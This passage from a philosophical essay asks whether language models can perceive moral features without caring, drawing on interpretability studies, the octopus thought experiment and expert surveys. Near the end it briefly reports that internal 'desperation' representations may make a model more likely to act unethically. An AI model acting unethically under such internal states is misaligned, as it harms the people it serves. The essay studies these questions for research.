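Irrelevant details influence people too. The researchers cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made shoppers more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made passers-by less so. Situationist philosophers infer from such results that small features of a situation explain behaviour better than character does. Critics dispute the experiments or reply, as McDowell presumably would, that real virtue is a rare skill. Shaw and colleagues didn't test people on the questions they gave the models, so their results can't show that models are more easily distracted than people.

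### Looking inside

These tests all measure models by their answers. Researchers can also examine what happens inside a model, because it produces long lists of numbers at every stage of processing a sentence, and they can read and alter those numbers.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked whether a model's internal numbers distinguish kinds of moral matter. The study used six categories from a theory in moral psychology: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each category had forty pairs of sentences, one with moral content and one closely matched but neutral. For each category, a simple classifier called a probe learned to tell the two apart using only the model's internal numbers. Each probe yields a direction, which is roughly the way the numbers shift when a sentence concerns, say, loyalty.

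The six directions were partly similar. They would be nearly the same if the model had only one general signal for moral content, and at right angles if it treated the categories as unrelated. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, their average similarity was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral properties such as tense and grammatical correctness. The pattern appeared early in training, before the probes reached their best accuracy. Sentences in which two categories conflict, such as one about a nurse who breaks the rules to ease a dying patient's pain, partly combined the two categories' directions, but most of what distinguished these sentences lay outside both.

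So these models distinguish sentences about loyalty from sentences about fairness, and also represent something the two have in common. That may be only emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to be more upsetting than neutral ones, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges not having run the comparison that would settle this. The study also covers only three fairly small models from one developer, and a probe can find information that the model never uses. In preliminary tests, altering the directions changed what one model wrote, but the tests lacked the controls needed to interpret the change.

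*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) examines what models do use. If a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified", some of its internal parts must have made that word more likely. Those parts might be responding to the moral matter, to the presence of a judgment about somebody's conduct, or simply to the word "morally". To separate these possibilities, the researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by only a word or so. One moral pair was "comforting a crying child at the playground" and "mocking a crying child at the playground". Other pairs concerned etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host at a party), prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip), taste, or the use of evidence. A further group described better and worse things without judging anyone. Five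 people who didn't know the purpose rated the pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 on which the raters agreed well enough.

They then ran fourteen models on the worse phrase of each pair, while copying in what one internal part had produced for the better phrase. If the model's verdict became more favourable, that part had contributed to the judgement. They had already found the ten parts of each model, called attention heads, that mattered most for moral verdicts. These heads mattered about as much for the other norms. Their share of the effect on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on the other norms when the prompt included the word "morally", and 0.90 times when it didn't. The same heads therefore contribute to negative verdicts on a theft, a risky shortcut and a rude remark. On 400 longer scenarios from an existing ethics test, removing these heads reduced the difference between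 the model's verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39 per cent, while removing ten heads at random reduced it by 1 to 3 per cent.

The researchers also studied smaller patterns of activity that seemed to mark moral content, and found that most of them depend on the cue word. In one small model, a group of 91 such patterns had an average activity of 0.150 when moral phrases ended in "morally" and 0.007 when the same phrases ended in "typically". Phrases about the weather or a building produced almost no activity until the researchers added "morally" to the end, which raised it to 0.096. This is another case of pre-highlighting, here by a single word. Someone who had tested only ordinary moral prompts would have mistaken these patterns for a response to right and wrong.

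Even so, the models could tell the norms apart. When the researchers asked which kind of matter a phrase concerned, each model's most probable answer matched the human raters' answer 81 to 92 per cent of the time. In seven of eight models, removing this information weakened the verdict on moral pairs by 2 to 11 per cent, and affected the other pairs less or not at all.

A defender of the concept claim might say that a model that condemns cruelty and bad manners with the same components understands cruelty as a kind of rudeness, which is close to what Blair thought about his prisoners. But it isn't clear that people are different. Liga and colleagues point out that psychologists disagree about whether moral judgement is a separate ability or one use of a general ability to evaluate conduct. Foot's comparison of morality with etiquette is compatible with either view.

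### Can a model be the outsider?

Language models look like a direct test of McDowell's claim that a complete outsider couldn't predict how a community uses a word such as "cruel". They apply moral words to new phrases without being given a rule.

Most of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the wording of the phrases already shows what matters morally. "Mocking" implies that the act is unkind, so a model that prefers "comforting" to "mocking" has done less than Vera had to do with her notebook of plain descriptions. Kilov and colleagues' second experiment is a better test because it removed the loaded words, and some models still did as well as people. If the models don't care about others, this result is evidence against the view that a learner must care about others just to pick out the right facts.

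It counts less against McDowell himself. He expected failure from an outsider who neither shares the community's concern nor tries to make sense of it, but he allowed that someone with enough affinity could follow the word's use without sharing the concern. A model's training text is full of people making sense of their concerns, and its affinity with them might consist in having absorbed a great deal of that. If so, a model is closer to Williams's observer, who grasps the point of a word without accepting it, than to McDowell's outsider. But it is disputed whether a program grasps the point of anything.

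Models bear more directly on uncodifiability, because a trained model is itself a mechanical procedure. A model whose answers never struck thoughtful people as wrong would in one sense be a code, though an unreadable one made of billions of numbers. No existing model comes close. If one did, McDowell could reply that nobody could learn from it what kindness is, or check its answers without appreciating the cases for themselves. Such a model would also fit Dancy's suggestion that a creature might master a shapeless concept without any rule, by learning as networks do. Its success would then not be evidence that cruel acts share a feature that anyone could state.

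Another objection is that a model trained on text knows only words. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recount a thought experiment by Bender and Koller. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages, and a clever octopus listens in. It learns to predict the messages so well that it can impersonate one of the two. But the imitation breaks down when a good reply depends on circumstances that the octopus can't observe, whereas Vera could see the village.

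Freire and colleagues also describe evidence on the other side. Researchers trained a model only to predict legal moves in Othello, and it developed an internal representation of the board. When they altered that representation, the model's predictions changed. A model trained on stories might similarly come to represent who was hurt, by whom, and who could have helped. That would be enough to find Mr Osei's forty pounds, but not obviously enough to know what it is like to be robbed, just as Mary did not learn from her studies what it is like to see red.

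### Copying and competence

A model that gives the right answer might be working out the case or repeating something from its training. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem in their 2026 road-map for evaluating the moral competence of language models, which Freire and colleagues summarise. This resembles the question of whether psychopaths' moral judgements are borrowed, though a model has far more text to borrow from than a person does. New stories, like those in Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, make simple repetition less likely. A model could still be combining many similar stories, but it is hard to say how that differs from what experienced people do.

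The road-map raises two further difficulties. Moral cases involve many considerations, including some that don't matter morally, so a test that varies only one of them may miss how a model handles the rest. A model can also answer from several incompatible points of view, depending on who is asking and how. It may condemn eating meat to one user and defend it to another, so a test that includes each question only once may record only one of the viewpoints the model can produce.

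Freire and colleagues add that people tend to give more credit to models' answers to moral questions than to human answers. This makes human ratings a doubtful measure of competence. In the second experiment, however, the judges sometimes preferred the human answers.

### If a model succeeded

Suppose a later model handles cases like Dana's as well as any human being, whatever their wording and whatever unpleasant story comes first, and the care home uses it to add up receipts. Nobody has asked it to look for theft, but it tells the manager that Mr Osei withdrew forty pounds more than his shopping cost, and that he may not be able to check this himself.

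Little's attention claim would still hold. She called the role of caring contingent, so something else may direct attention in its place, as training did for the bored lifeguard. But unlike the lifeguard, who knew which signs to look for, the model would notice things that nobody had listed. The claim would then matter less in practice, since a care home could buy a program to notice things. A defender might answer that the model learned what to notice from people who cared, and that its judgement would become outdated without them, just as Mary's instrument for finding red things depends on people who see colours.

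The model would be a stronger challenge to the concept claim. Its defenders can say that the model's understanding is borrowed, like that of the speaker who has never seen green, but they expected borrowed understanding to fail on new cases, where there is no usage to copy, and the model's doesn't. They could look for harder cases, such as a mistake shared by a whole community. A model trained only on what the villagers wrote might never raise the question of why they mind chained horses and not chained dogs. If its output did raise the question and include a good argument for bringing the dogs indoors, the defenders would have to say that it still lacks something that never shows in its judgements. Zagzebski has an answer of this kind, because she thinks that someone who has never felt pity can't understand "pitiful", even if he always picks out the right person. He might then lack only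 the knowledge of what pity is like.

The identity claim may be easier to defend when the model answers a question about Dana than when it reports the receipts. In answering the question, the model reports what stands out for people like Ruth, and McDowell can deny that anything is salient to the model itself. With the receipts, the model acts without being asked, and someone might explain its report by how it saw the situation, as McDowell explained Nadia's visit to her friend by how she saw the evening. To assess that explanation, we would need to know what else the model reports. If it sends the manager the same message about a missing box of paper clips, it is checking sums. If it writes only when somebody could be hurt, it is harder to say that it has found the right fact without being moved by it in any sense. A defender of the identity claim could then accept that the model sees what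 matters, or insist that being moved requires a feeling.

A Humean would say that the model has information about Mr Osei and something that functions like a desire. Liga and colleagues' experiments don't support this view, even though removing the information about which norm is at stake only slightly weakened the models' verdicts. A verdict in those experiments was a choice of word, and completing a sentence with "wrong" isn't a motive to act. On Michael Smith's account, a model that kept raising the matter until Mr Osei had his money back would seem to have a desire. Sinhababu's comparison of kindness with hunger suggests that desire involves more than this, since Ines was also impatient and distressed.

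### Would it lack concern?

These verdicts can't settle whether it is possible to see what matters without caring about it unless the model in fact doesn't care. Concern lasts and shows in both feeling and action, and a model might have only some of these features.

Freire and colleagues think that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it. They mention that people's moral decisions affect their own lives in a way that a model's decisions don't affect the model. This is a reason to doubt that a model has interests of its own, but having something at stake oneself is different from caring about someone else, as when a dying woman cares what happens to her grandchildren after her death.

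Their review also contains a better reason for doubt, a proposal by Murray Shanahan and colleagues that we understand a model's conversation as role-play. If the model writes that it is worried about Mr Osei, the worry may belong to the character of a helpful assistant, as a villain's threats belong to the villain and not to the actor. Developers train models to sound considerate, so we should expect considerate words whether or not there is any concern behind them. A model can also adopt many viewpoints, and it is unclear which of them would be its own. A disposition that changes with the user, or after a story about a smelly station, hardly looks lasting. But people's concern also varies with their circumstances, and the theology students presumably still cared about others when they were in a hurry.

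Some evidence points the other way. Shaw and colleagues report that in 2026 Nicholas Sofroniew and others found representations inside a language model that become active in situations associated with a particular emotion. Representations connected with desperation may make the model more likely to act unethically. If something in a model works as desperation does, something in it might also work as sympathy does. But a novelist must understand desperation to write a desperate character, and these representations may be closer to that understanding than to the feeling. The comparison is imperfect, because the representations affect what the model does, while novelists don't usually act as their characters would.

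Experts are mostly sceptical that present AI models feel anything, and divided about future ones. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 3 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, and 82 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey, the typical AI researcher gave a 1 per cent chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, but 25 per cent for 2034 and 70 per cent for 2100. These figures are only opinions, since there is no agreed test for subjective experience. Philosophers also disagree about whether concern requires feeling, for example whether Kant's man of duty still cared about the people he helped after his sympathy had gone.

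This makes it difficult to use a successful model as evidence for either side. Someone who takes its good judgement as a sign that it must care can never count a model as a counterexample, while someone who rules out concern because the model is a computer program will count every success as one. It would be fairer to decide beforehand what would show that a model cares, and then look for that separately from how well it picks out what matters. With people, we often look at what they are willing to give up. Ruth climbed four flights of stairs and Nadia missed a party, but it is hard to say what a model would give up by helping Mr Osei.
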